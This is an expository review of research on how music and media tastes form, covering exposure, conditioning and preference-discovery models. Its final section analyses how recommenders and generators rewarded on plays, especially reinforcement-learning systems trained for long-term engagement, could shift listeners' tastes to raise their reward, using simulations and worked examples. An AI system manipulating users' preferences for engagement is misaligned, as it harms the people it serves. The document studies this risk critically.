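In 1989 the marketing researchers Morris Holbrook and Robert Schindler played 108 people excerpts from 28 hit songs released over more than 50 years. Listeners tended to prefer the songs that were popular when they were about 24. Davies and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with about 1,000 people and found that preference peaked nearer 17.

The peak could mean that the mind is especially open to new music at that age. But young people also hear the hits of the day more often, and may later associate them with friends and first loves. Unusually good memory for those songs does not fully explain the peak. In a study McDermott describes, people remembered songs from their high school years no better than faces from their yearbooks.

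Most people probably liked many of these songs from the start, so the studies are better evidence of how long tastes last than of how dislike turns into liking. They also compare people of different ages at one time. To find out whether tastes settle in youth, researchers would have to introduce the same unfamiliar music to people of different ages and follow them for years.

### Nudging listeners toward an unfamiliar genre

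Streaming services could in principle help people acquire new tastes. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, asked Spotify users to explore a genre over six weeks. Participants chose from a list of 13 genres, with those furthest from their usual music at the top. Classical was the most popular choice.

1. In the first session, each participant received a playlist from the chosen genre. At random, half the playlists leaned toward songs typical of the genre, and half toward songs that resembled the participant's existing favourites.
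2. In three later sessions, participants rated the previous playlist and used a slider to make the next one more typical or more personal.
3. At the last session, Liang and Willemsen checked whether the participants' most-played tracks on Spotify had moved closer to the genre.

Of the 338 people in the analysis, 251 completed all four sessions. The first playlist nudged people's choices without restricting them. In the second session, people who had started with typical songs set the slider about 0.08 closer to the typical end, on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference faded in later sessions. The share of people who played the playlist at least twice fell from 86% for the first playlist to 55% for the third.

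By the sixth week, participants' most-played tracks had moved slightly toward their chosen genre. The average distance between their music and the genre fell by 0.034, with distances ranging from about 0 to 1. It fell more among those who had started with typical songs, even though the effect on the slider had disappeared.

This is weak evidence of a new taste. Participants had agreed to listen to the playlists, and those plays alone could have changed their most-played tracks. Liang and Willemsen had no comparison group without the tool, so they couldn't rule out other causes. Participants found the playlists more helpful over time but not more satisfying, although one would expect their satisfaction to rise if they were learning to like the genre. The researchers didn't check what participants played after the six weeks ended, so they couldn't tell whether the change lasted.

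Varied recommendations may make people more willing to explore an unfamiliar genre. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), 110 people who hardly knew or liked electronic music received daily recommendations for 12 weeks. Those who got more varied recommendations became more willing to explore electronic playlists. People who won't play a genre have little chance to acquire a taste for it, though being willing to explore it isn't the same as liking it.

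It's unclear whether listeners should start a new genre with its most typical songs. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) found that Deezer users tended to enter a new genre gradually, through popular songs that were less typical of it, before moving to more typical ones. But in Liang and Willemsen's experiment, people who had chosen a distant genre were more satisfied with the typical playlist than with the personal one. Perhaps the participants wanted to hear the genre they had chosen, whereas Deezer users may have come across a new genre because its popular songs were everywhere.

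### Skill, discovery or a new value?

Suppose a woman disliked opera at 20 and loves it at 40. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker would have said that her basic preferences had stayed the same. In a 1977 paper they argued that people produce their enjoyment of music from time and skill, and that the skill grows as they listen. At 20 she got little from an evening at the opera because she couldn't follow it. Twenty years of listening made each evening more rewarding, so she chose to spend more evenings there.

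She may instead have discovered a preference she already had. Perhaps she had misjudged opera because she had heard only one bad performance or assumed it was for people unlike her.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a third possibility, in which a person comes to value something she did not value before. Callard calls this aspiration. A student in a music appreciation class may not yet care much about the music, but she senses something in it worth caring about and tries to become someone who cares about it. She can't fully explain her reasons in advance, because understanding them is part of what she hopes to gain.

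Kevin Melchionne, who writes on aesthetics, distinguishes acquired taste from discovered taste. He treats acquiring a taste as deliberate and warns that people who do it may deceive themselves. Someone who wants to be an opera lover, for example, may persuade herself that she enjoys opera.

These accounts fit different cases. Skill is a good explanation for music that people have to learn to follow, but eating chili takes little skill. Discovery would explain why a child who refuses a food likes it at the first bite. It explains less well why people come to enjoy the burn of chili after disliking it through many meals.

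### A model of preference discovery

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, worked out the discovery account mathematically. Their model has a consumer who doesn't know her own tastes and a provider who decides what she tries. Her enjoyment of a bundle, such as a playlist, is

enjoyment = baseline + (amount of each good × its true value to her) + chance,

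with the middle term added up over all the goods in the bundle. The true values never change. She estimates them from everything she has tried, and revises her estimates when she enjoys something more or less than she expected.

Suppose a listener has heard one pop song and one jazz song. She truly likes both genres equally, at 1.0 per song, but by chance she estimates 1.2 for pop and 0.8 for jazz. The table shows how the model would revise these estimates after different playlists, leaving out the baseline and any further chance variation.

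| Next playlist | Expected enjoyment | Actual enjoyment | New estimate, pop | New estimate, jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jazz song | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| One of each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| One pop song and two jazz songs | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 0.87 |

When she hears the jazz song on its own, she likes it more than she expected and corrects her estimate. When she hears one jazz song and one pop song, her two mistakes cancel out, so she isn't surprised and learns nothing. A provider who knew her mistakes could keep selling her this mix without ever correcting them. The last playlist is also better than she expected, but she can't tell which songs made it better. She raises both estimates, including the one for pop, which was already too high.

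Della Lena and colleagues proved that, over the long run, people learn fastest when they try each good separately and equally often. They also showed how a provider can influence learning without knowing anyone's tastes. People learn slowest when they keep trying the combination that already dominates their past experience, which the researchers call popularity bias. Someone who always hears pop and jazz together becomes surer of how much she likes the mixture, but no surer of which genre she prefers. People learn faster when they try goods they have rarely had together.

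In their model, a monopolist that knows nothing about the consumer's tastes does best by offering popular combinations if it expects her to be disappointed by what she tries, and unfamiliar ones if it expects her to be pleasantly surprised. They suggest Netflix's "Top 10" lists as an example of the first approach and Spotify's "Discover Weekly" of the second.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Della Lena and colleagues did not test them on real consumers. They applied the model to 680 films only to illustrate how it works, treating actors as goods and box-office earnings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. Repetition in the model can't change how much the consumer truly likes anything, so the model leaves out boredom and the mere-exposure effect.

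### Telling discovery from alteration

If people only discover their tastes through exposure, their predictions of how much they will enjoy something should change while their average enjoyment stays the same, whereas enjoyment itself should change if exposure alters their tastes. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking people how much they expect to enjoy a piece of music just before they hear it, and how much they are enjoying it while it plays.

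| | Enjoyment expected beforehand | Enjoyment while listening |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a fixed preference | Moves toward actual enjoyment | Stays about the same |
| Growing skill | Rises | Rises as the person follows the music better |
| A new value | Rises | Rises, even if skill does not |

Learning to like chili is better described as a change in preference than as the discovery of one, since people come to enjoy a burn they still feel. But someone could reply that fear had hidden a pleasure that was there from the start. To settle this, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a person's true preference about something they can't yet enjoy, and it's not obvious what evidence could decide that.

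Researchers could also test whether tastes are fixed by varying the order in which people hear music. They could randomly assign people to spend several months with jazz and then several with opera, or the reverse. If tastes are fixed, the two groups should end up with similar opinions of each genre once they have heard enough of each separately. Hearing them separately matters because, as Della Lena and colleagues showed, badly chosen bundles can keep people mistaken about a fixed preference. If the groups still differed long afterwards, the music they heard first would probably have changed their tastes.

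Asking people whether they are glad to have acquired a taste would not show how they acquired it. Someone who had discovered a hidden love of opera would say yes, but so might someone whose taste a streaming service had shaped for its own benefit. According to *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025), the evidence on whether recommendations reinforce people's preferences is still mixed.

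## Can pairing or reward attach liking to a formula?

Someone who keeps hearing the same four chords under happy film scenes may come to like the chords because of the scenes. This is evaluative conditioning, in which liking or dislike carries over from one thing to another that appears with it. Many experiments have used pairing to change how much people like simple things such as made-up brand names, but there is little evidence that it works for music. Reward involves operant conditioning, in which the results of an action change how often a person repeats it. For example, someone may keep opening a music app because it occasionally plays a favourite song. Reward can make people do something more often without making them like it more.

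Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, distinguish pairing and reward from mere exposure by what repeats. In mere exposure, one thing repeats on its own. In evaluative conditioning, two things repeat together, and in operant learning, an action repeats with its result.

### Separating pairing from exposure

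Every pairing is also an exposure, so an experimenter testing pairing has to keep the number of exposures equal and change only what comes with them. In an invented example, each listener hears three unfamiliar chord sequences 20 times each and never hears a fourth. The experimenter counterbalances the sequences across groups.

| What accompanied the sequence | Plays | Average liking, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
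| Nothing (never played) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Neutral scenes | 20 | 4.5 |
| Pleasant scenes | 20 | 5.0 |
| Unpleasant scenes | 20 | 4.2 |

Exposure adds 0.5 points, and pleasant scenes add another 0.5. An experimenter who compared only the sequence paired with pleasant scenes and the one listeners never heard would wrongly credit the scenes with the full 1-point difference. Experimenters often compare pleasant pairings with unpleasant ones. This cancels out the effect of exposure, but the 0.8-point gap combines a gain from the pleasant pairing with a loss from the unpleasant one.

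Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974) ran an experiment of this kind in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*. They showed 96 students photographs of 12 Chinese men, each up to 25 times. They told half the students that the men were famous scholars and the other half that the men were criminals. Some students in each half also heard a word with every photograph, either a field of study such as geology or a crime such as arson.

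Students who were told only at the start that the men were criminals gave them lower ratings, but the ratings still rose with exposure. When a crime accompanied every photograph, overall ratings hardly rose, and ratings of goodness and honesty fell. Naming a field of study each time did not make ratings rise faster than exposure alone, perhaps because a word like "geology" is not very pleasant. The students may also have been judging each man's character from his crime, rather than absorbing an unpleasant feeling.

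A generally unpleasant setting may affect liking less than something paired specifically with the item. Zajonc and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson in which people sat on uncomfortable stools in hot cubicles that smelled of formaldehyde. The setting did not weaken the effect of repetition, even with up to 50 exposures. If pleasant settings work the same way, a song that happens to play during a good evening may gain less appeal than one that always accompanies a particular happy moment.

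### How large is the effect?

*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of pairing on liking of d = 0.52, with a margin of error of about 0.06. This effect is close in size to Bornstein's estimate for mere exposure. It means that a random rating of an item with a pleasant partner would be higher than one of a comparison item about 64 times in 100. The effect was larger when people knew which items went together, when they could consciously see the partner, and when liking was measured by their own ratings rather than indirectly. About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

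More pairings strengthen the effect only up to a point, which was about 20 in research by Baeyens and colleagues cited by Walther, Weil and Langer (2011).

The effect is smaller when researchers try to change attitudes that people already have. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis with 23,845 participants, examined attempts to change existing attitudes and behaviour. The average effect was 0.21 on a scale similar to d, or about 56 times in 100. It was weaker when researchers waited before measuring it, and there were some signs of publication bias. Unlike Hofmann's team, the researchers found larger effects on indirect measures than on people's stated opinions. They concluded that the method was "minimally efficient".

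### Do people have to notice the pairing?

Most listeners don't notice which chords accompany a film scene. If pairing works only when people notice it, a chord sequence is less likely to benefit than a famous theme tune.

In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported that people could acquire a preference without noticing the pairing that produced it. They asked participants to act as security guards and watch a screen for certain images. Among the images participants were supposed to ignore, one Pokémon character always appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Participants tended to prefer the character shown with pleasant items, even if they could not describe the pairings afterwards.

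In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021), Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated the experiment, with advice from Olson and Fazio, on 1,478 people at 12 laboratories. Each character appeared 20 times with its partners. The researchers then removed everyone who seemed to have noticed the pairings, using four definitions of noticing.

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, reanalysed the data and added a stricter test that excluded anyone who met any of the definitions.

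| Who the researchers removed | People left | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Those who correctly described both pairings (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 1,340 | 0.12 |
| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 |
| Those who said "yes" when asked directly if there had been pairings | 755 | 0.03 |
| Those who said "yes" and correctly matched the characters to their partners | 1,060 | 0.05 |
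| Anyone who met at least one of these definitions | 665 | 0.00 |

Only the effect in the top row was statistically significant. Olson and Fazio regarded the result as a successful replication, while some of their co-authors thought it counted against learning without awareness. The first four effects did not differ significantly from one another, but this comparison is not very informative because the groups contained many of the same people.

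Kurdi and colleagues traced the disagreement to 333 people who had noticed part of the pattern. Olson and Fazio's rule counted them as unaware, but someone who remembers only that one character appeared with nice pictures still has a good reason to prefer it.

The definitions of who had noticed the pairing were unreliable. For nearly half the participants, they conflicted in ways that differences in strictness couldn't explain. A strict definition can also exclude people who hadn't noticed the pairing. Someone who likes a character without knowing why might conclude that it must have appeared with pleasant pictures, and so seem to have noticed.

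Some experiments avoid this problem by preventing people from noticing the pairing, either by showing the images very briefly or by distracting the participants. According to Kurdi and colleagues, these experiments have mostly found no effect. Together with the result for the 665 people, this makes it unlikely that unnoticed pairing has more than a small effect on liking.

### When the pairing stops

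Psychologists use three procedures to find out how lasting the new liking is:

- In **extinction**, the item keeps appearing but its partner does not, as when a film's theme later plays on the radio.
- In **counter-conditioning**, the item appears with a partner of the opposite kind, such as a cheerful theme in an advertisement about road deaths.
- In **revaluation**, people change their minds about the partner itself, for example because they come to dislike the film.

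Hofmann's meta-analysis found a smaller effect after extinction, in which people see or hear the item without what it was paired with, but Hughes and colleagues describe the remaining effect as substantial. Extinction also exposes people to the item more often, which might itself restore some of the lost liking. Counter-conditioning, which pairs the item with something of the opposite value, is often more effective than extinction. Studies by Baeyens and colleagues suggest that liking can also change through revaluation, when people come to feel differently about what the item was paired with. If so, a song could lose some of its appeal when its singer is disgraced.

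Hughes's team tested how well liking lasts when people learn it through their own actions. In seven preregistered experiments, 1,071 people pressed one key when they saw a picture of pleasant food and another when they saw unpleasant food. Each key made a different invented brand name appear. This procedure can make people prefer the name that follows the pleasant food. It can also make them prefer a Chinese symbol that leads to the same name, even though the symbol never appears with food.

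Attempts to remove these preferences mostly failed. In one experiment, however, researchers changed them by replacing pleasant food with unpleasant food, or the reverse.

In the symbol experiment, liking spread between two things connected only by a shared element. A formula such as a chord sequence could connect a new song to an old favourite in the same way. But Hughes's participants practised the connections 80 times and were corrected after every mistake, which is very different from casually hearing familiar chords in a new song.

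### Music and pens

*The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (Gorn, 1982) reports the best-known experiment on music and conditioning. Gorn showed students a slide of a light blue or beige pen while they heard either music from the film *Grease* or Indian classical music, which most of them disliked. Students then chose a pen to keep. They were almost three times as likely to choose the colour on the slide if they had heard the music they liked.

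This was a surprisingly large effect for a single pairing. The students knew the study was about music for a pen advertisement, and they had to walk to one side of the room or the other, depending on which colour they chose. They might have guessed what Gorn expected and gone along with it.

Seven years later, Kellaris and Cox tested this possibility in three experiments, reported in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising*. In the first, students took a pen from a box of mixed colours, and the researchers identified their choices from the ink on their questionnaires. In the second, students read and heard a description of Gorn's procedure, imagined the music, and chose a pen. The third used real music again, with either Gorn's procedure or the disguised one from the first experiment.

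| Experiment | Music | Chose the advertised pen, liked music | Chose the advertised pen, disliked music |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, disguised procedure | Mozart or Milhaud | 89 of 158 (56%) | 83 of 141 (59%) |
| Second, Gorn's procedure | Imagined | 45 of 70 (64%) | 24 of 66 (36%) |
| Third, Gorn's procedure | The Beatles or Ravi Shankar | 22 of 41 (54%) | 23 of 47 (49%) |
| Third, disguised procedure | The Beatles or Ravi Shankar | 25 of 43 (58%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

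Music affected students' choice of pen only when they imagined the music. Students in the first experiment rated Mozart 6.01 out of 7 and Milhaud 1.37, so a weak difference in liking can't explain the failure to find an effect. The margin of error was about 11 percentage points, which rules out an effect as large as Gorn's but not a gain of a few points.

Kellaris and Cox suggested that Gorn's students might have been doing what they thought was expected of them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Gorn's own procedure had no effect in the third experiment, where students could have guessed its purpose just as easily. Gorn's result may also have been partly due to chance.

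Later attempts have been no more encouraging. In *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, Pitt and Abratt (1988) failed to influence people's choices of potentially embarrassing products. In 2014, Vermeulen and colleagues combined the results of three new experiments and found no effect. The following year, Vermeulen and Beukeboom reported a weak effect for products that people choose without much thought, but none for products they care more about.

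### Can music gain liking from its partner?

The pen experiments used music to try to make people like a pen. Pairing attaches liking to a musical formula only if it makes people like the music itself more.

*Evaluative conditioning of responses to unfamiliar chords by exposure to valenced images* directly tested whether pairing chords with pictures changes how much people like them. Listeners heard single chords from the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which were new to them, alongside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They liked chords they had already heard with a picture more than chords they had not heard before, but it made little difference whether the picture was pleasant. The experiment therefore supported mere exposure and found no substantial evidence of evaluative conditioning. It doesn't rule out a small conditioning effect, or one that requires a longer piece of music or pairing with something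 more moving than a picture.

Sounds may also be harder to condition than odors. Pützer, Otto and Wolf (2019) reached this conclusion in *Odors Are More Sensitive to Evaluative Conditioning than Sounds* after testing 48 people.

Even so, many people have a song that reminds them of a wedding or a funeral. *Ring My Bell*, a book chapter on music and emotion, describes evaluative conditioning as one way that music comes to arouse feelings. But music can come to arouse a feeling without becoming better liked. A hymn from a parent's funeral can make someone cry whether or not they enjoy the tune.

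### Unpredictable rewards

Operant conditioning concerns what people and animals do, so experimenters can study it without asking anyone what they like. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner compared rules for rewarding animals with food. Pigeons that get food after a fixed number of pecks tend to pause after each reward. If the number varies unpredictably around the same average, they peck quickly with few pauses. Animals that have been rewarded only occasionally tend to keep responding longer after the rewards stop.

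One reason for this persistence is that it can be hard to tell when occasional, random rewards have ended. Suppose an app has always played a favourite song when a user opened it, and then stops. The user can notice the change the first time. If the app had instead played a favourite at random one time in ten, there would be a 35% chance of hearing none in ten openings even if nothing had changed (0.9¹⁰). The chance of hearing none falls below 5% only at 29 openings, so the user could keep checking for a long time after the rewards had ended.

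People respond to rewards online in a similar way. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. The timing of the posts fitted a model in which people post more often when their recent posts have earned more "likes". The researchers then controlled the number of likes in an experiment with 176 people and confirmed that likes affected how often people posted.

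This is good evidence that social rewards change behaviour, but it doesn't show that unpredictability is responsible. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of likes, one on a regular schedule and the other at random. The study also measured only how often people posted, not whether they came to enjoy posting more.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Much of their evidence comes from rats. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, stop seeking food but still make the facial movements that a sweet taste normally produces. Stimulating the dopamine system can make rats work harder for sugar without any sign that they enjoy it more.

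People can also keep consuming something they don't enjoy. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale, even though they disliked it. In a meeting room, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Habit explains this better than wanting does, because the usual setting seems to have prompted them to eat without much thought.

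The clearest evidence on media comes from people who try to use their phones less. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. People who were offered money to reduce their social media use still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Many people also limited their own future use when given the option. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though that figure depends on their model. Music may be different, since few people regret an hour of listening as they might regret an hour of scrolling.

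Wanting and liking may also be harder to separate in music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, one that blocks some of its effects, and a placebo, in separate sessions. The first drug increased both the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to get more of it, and the second reduced both. The study was small, but it is a reason not to assume that findings from rats given sugar apply to people listening to music.

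A rise in plays could therefore mean that listeners like a formula more, or only that something else rewards them for playing it. A teenager might play every new song in a style because friends talk about them at school. If the friends stopped talking about the songs and the teenager stopped listening, the reward probably changed what the teenager played without creating a taste for the style.

### From brands to songs and stories

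Experimenters usually choose items that people know nothing about, so that any liking must come from the pairing. But most adults have heard a common chord sequence thousands of times, with love scenes, car advertisements and sad songs, so another 20 happy scenes would add little to what they already associate with it. The small effects on existing attitudes in the 2025 meta-analysis are probably a better guide here than Hofmann's average. Pairing is more likely to make listeners like a new and distinctive sound, especially if they notice what it accompanies.

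For people to like a formula, their liking would also have to spread to new songs that use it. The chord experiment found no clear effect of pairing even on the chords that people had heard, and Kathios and colleagues found that listeners mainly came to like particular melodies rather than the pattern behind them. Hughes's work with symbols shows that liking can spread through a shared element, but these experiments provide no comparable result for songs or chords.

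Stories may suit conditioning better because a plot formula often includes its own reward. In a detective story, the puzzle leads to a solution, and in a romance, the quarrel leads to a reunion. Readers know the pattern and encounter it in book after book, so they could come to enjoy the quarrel because they expect the reunion. But they might equally enjoy quarrels for the suspense or the dialogue. Removing the reunion from some of the books wouldn't easily show which explanation is right, because it would also change the story.

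## What could a system rewarded on audience response exploit?

A system rewarded on audience response, such as the number of plays, can increase its reward in two ways. It can offer works that resemble what people already know and like, or it can make people familiar with something new so that they play it more later. The first approach works even if only immediate responses are rewarded, but the second often reduces plays at first, so it increases the reward only if later responses also count.

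An optimizer is any process that selects or generates works so as to raise a measured reward. A streaming service's recommender is one, and so is a record company that keeps funding whatever sold last year. Optimizing doesn't require any knowledge of psychology. If repeating a song raises plays, trial and error can lead to more repetition even if nobody intended it.

What an optimizer can exploit depends on what it controls. A recommender with a fixed catalogue controls only how often people hear each song, while a generator can also produce any number of new songs using the same formula. To benefit from an acquired taste, a service must also keep its audience, since it gains little from spending months teaching listeners to enjoy a style if they then listen to it elsewhere.

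### Immediate and later rewards

Recommenders have traditionally aimed to give users what they want now. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a growing trend toward maximizing long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase its total reward. They argue that such a system has an incentive to shift users' tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. More content may exist for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one.

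Researchers ran several recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences toward a single point. One that considered only the next response did the same to a lesser degree. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure of unwanted influence, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one. The short-term one scored 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences.

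The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people choose the preferences that will be most convenient to have. The results show what a recommender could do to such people, but not whether real listeners are like them.

The simulation also shows that a short-term reward removes the incentive to sacrifice plays now for more plays later, but doesn't prevent changes in taste. A company can accidentally restore that incentive if its engineers train each version of a recommender on immediate plays alone, but keep whichever version produced the most listening over three months. If one version happens to build a taste that increases listening in the third month, they will tend to keep it.

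### Three equations for changing taste

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives equations for three psychological effects: mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation (people's tendency to return to their usual level of satisfaction after a change).

The equations describe each work by a list of numbers, v, with one number for each feature, such as how fast or how acoustic a song is. Another list, π, describes the listener's taste for those features. Multiplying each feature by the taste for it and adding up the results gives the dot product of the two lists. The listener's response to the work is this dot product plus some random variation.

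After each recommendation, the taste changes according to one of these rules:

- In mere exposure, the change is γ(v − π). The taste moves a fixed fraction, γ, of the way toward the work, whether or not the listener liked it.
- In operant conditioning, the change is γ|s|(v − π) after a pleasant surprise and γ|s|(−v − π) after a disappointment, where s is the amount of surprise. The taste moves toward the work or toward its opposite, and moves further if the surprise is larger.
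- In hedonic adaptation, the change is γ(b − π), where b is a fixed baseline taste. The taste moves back toward b regardless of what the system recommends.

Surprise (s) depends on how the listener's rating compares with a weighted average of earlier ratings. The paper's printed formula subtracts the rating from this average, which would turn a disappointing song into a pleasant surprise. To match the paper's explanation, the formula should be s = arctan(rating − average). Arctan limits the effect of very large surprises. If the average is 0.3 and the listener rates a song 0.5, s is about 0.20, and with γ at 0.1 the listener's taste moves about 2% of the way toward the song. A rating of 0.1 would move it about 2% of the way toward the song's opposite.

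The psychological evidence supports these equations only loosely. Curmei and colleagues introduce mere exposure with the story of the student in the black bag. They also cite a better test, in which Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products. Each extra exposure raised ratings of the products' proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

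Two experiments are cited as evidence of hedonic adaptation. In one, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In the other, happiness with paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These results look like people tiring of a particular work. But the equation moves the listener's whole taste back to a baseline, so it can't describe someone who is tired of one song but eager to hear another like it.

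The equation for conditioning has a different weakness. Operant conditioning concerns behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that they had to assume it can change preferences too.

### What happened to the simulated listeners

Curmei and colleagues then ran the equations with 1,000 or 5,000 randomly generated items. The recommenders had to estimate the listener's taste from ratings. One chose items at random, one always showed the same item, and a "greedy" one always chose the item with the highest predicted rating. Others used a softmax rule, which favours highly rated items but sometimes picks lower-rated ones.

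With mere exposure, showing the same item repeatedly pulled the listener's taste all the way to that item. The greedy recommender did the same, because it soon settled on one item and kept recommending it. With softmax, the listener's taste kept moving among the items. Engagement was highest when the softmax rule strongly favoured the top items and exposure had a large effect on taste.

With operant conditioning, tastes rose and collapsed in cycles. The greedy recommender began with an item that the listener liked more than expected, which moved the listener's taste toward the item and raised the next rating. Once the listener's expectations caught up, a slight disappointment weakened the taste and made the next play more disappointing, until the listener had almost no preferences left. Rising expectations caused this collapse, although it looks like boredom. The researchers knew of no evidence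 for such cycles in psychology and suggested that the equation might be wrong.

Hedonic adaptation on its own returned listeners to their baseline whatever the recommender did. Combined with mere exposure, it limited how far their tastes could move. For example, if exposure had a strength of 0.1 and adaptation a strength of 0.01, constantly showing one work would hold a listener's taste ten-elevenths of the way from the baseline to the work. The taste would gradually return to the baseline if the exposures stopped, so an optimizer would have to keep showing the work to maintain the change.

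The researchers also designed a "persistent" recommender that pushes tastes further in whatever direction they have just moved. If a listener has recently drifted from folk toward country, it stops offering folk and recommends items further in the direction of country. They compared it with softmax on two common measures of quality:

- Engagement was the listener's average rating.
- Diversity was the entropy of what the listener consumed, which is high when plays are spread evenly over many items.

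If tastes are fixed, no recommender can beat softmax on both engagement and diversity, and the persistent recommender did worse. But when exposure could change tastes, with γ at 0.1, the persistent recommender achieved more of both than softmax. It kept the listener's taste circling quickly among the items, so the listener consumed a wide variety of them and liked each one because their taste had just moved toward it.

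This happened in a simulation with only two features and no boredom, so a real service might not be able to do the same. The result still shows that these measures can't rule out manipulation, because people can play a wide variety of music out of curiosity or because a recommender keeps changing their taste.

### A worked example

A small invented example shows when building a taste increases the optimizer's reward. A listener's taste is (0.3, 0.5), and γ is 0.1. The optimizer can play F, a formula song with features (1, 0), or G, an alternative with features (0, 0.7).

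At the first play, F gets a response of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and G gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. An optimizer that counts only the next response therefore plays G. This moves the audience's taste closer to G, so G gets the higher response next time too, and the optimizer never plays F.

Always playing F produces a higher total response in the long run. Each play closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the listener's taste and F, so the taste for the first feature rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and then to 0.433. G is still ahead after two plays, 0.71 to 0.67. F leads 1.10 to 1.09 after three plays and 5.44 to 3.99 after ten.

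The better choice therefore depends on how many plays the optimizer's reward covers. G is better for one or two plays, and F is better for three or more. The reward might instead cover an unlimited number of plays, giving each response a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. Always playing F then beats always playing G if that fraction is more than about one half.

So far the listener never gets bored. To add boredom, subtract 0.05 from the response for every earlier play of the identical song.

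| Play | G, without boredom | The same F each time, with boredom | A new song on F's formula each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2nd | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 3rd | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 8th | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 11th | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The response to the identical song peaks at the fifth play and then falls. With a penalty of 0.03 instead of 0.05, the peak would come at the tenth play, close to the peak in the Deezer logs. Changing the penalty can put the peak almost anywhere, so that match isn't evidence for the model.

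The last column shows why a generator might have an advantage over a recommender with a small catalogue. If new songs that follow the formula avoid the boredom penalty, each one benefits from the taste that earlier songs built, and the response reaches 0.76 by the eleventh song.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Liking carries over completely to new songs. The model describes a song only by its features, so a new song with the same features gains as much as a repeated one. The experiments on structural mere exposure give only weak support for this in music.
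- Listeners never tire of the formula. If every earlier song on the formula reduced the response by 0.02, the response would peak at 0.56 with the 13th song and then decline.
- Exposure has a strong effect. With γ at 0.02 instead of 0.1, F wouldn't take the lead in total response until the 11th play.
- The listener keeps listening. Someone who dislikes the first play of F may skip the rest, in which case the optimizer never recovers what it gave up by not playing G.
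- F has a stronger feature than G. If F's features were (0.7, 0), always playing it would never overtake always playing G. Building a taste pays only if it will eventually produce a larger response than the taste the listener already had.

In the model, playing F also makes the listener like G less. After ten plays, the response to G would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.12. Mere exposure doesn't obviously work this way, since people can come to like one song without liking another less. The closest evidence is from Mrkva and Van Boven, whose participants gave lower ratings to items shown once when other items in the series appeared more often.

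An optimizer with no incentive to plan ahead can also build a taste, because playing something already familiar can strengthen that familiarity. If the listener's taste had started at (0.4, 0.5), F would have won the first round by 0.40 to 0.35. A short-term optimizer would then have kept playing it, and without boredom the response would have reached 0.79 by the eleventh play.

### When the audience's choices train the generator

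People often pick their favourites from a generative model's output, and developers can use those picks to train the next version. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied what could happen if the model and its users' taste both kept changing. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The generator produces a set of candidates.
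2. Users pick one, favouring candidates whose features match their taste.
3. The developers retrain the generator on these picks, sometimes mixed with reference data, which is real material from outside the loop.
4. The users' taste moves a small step toward the average output of the new generator.

The last step reuses the mere-exposure equation, with the average output in place of a single work. The researchers assumed this change in taste rather than measuring it. They cite studies in which AI writing tools changed what people wrote or believed, but those studies didn't measure whether repeated exposure made people like the output more.

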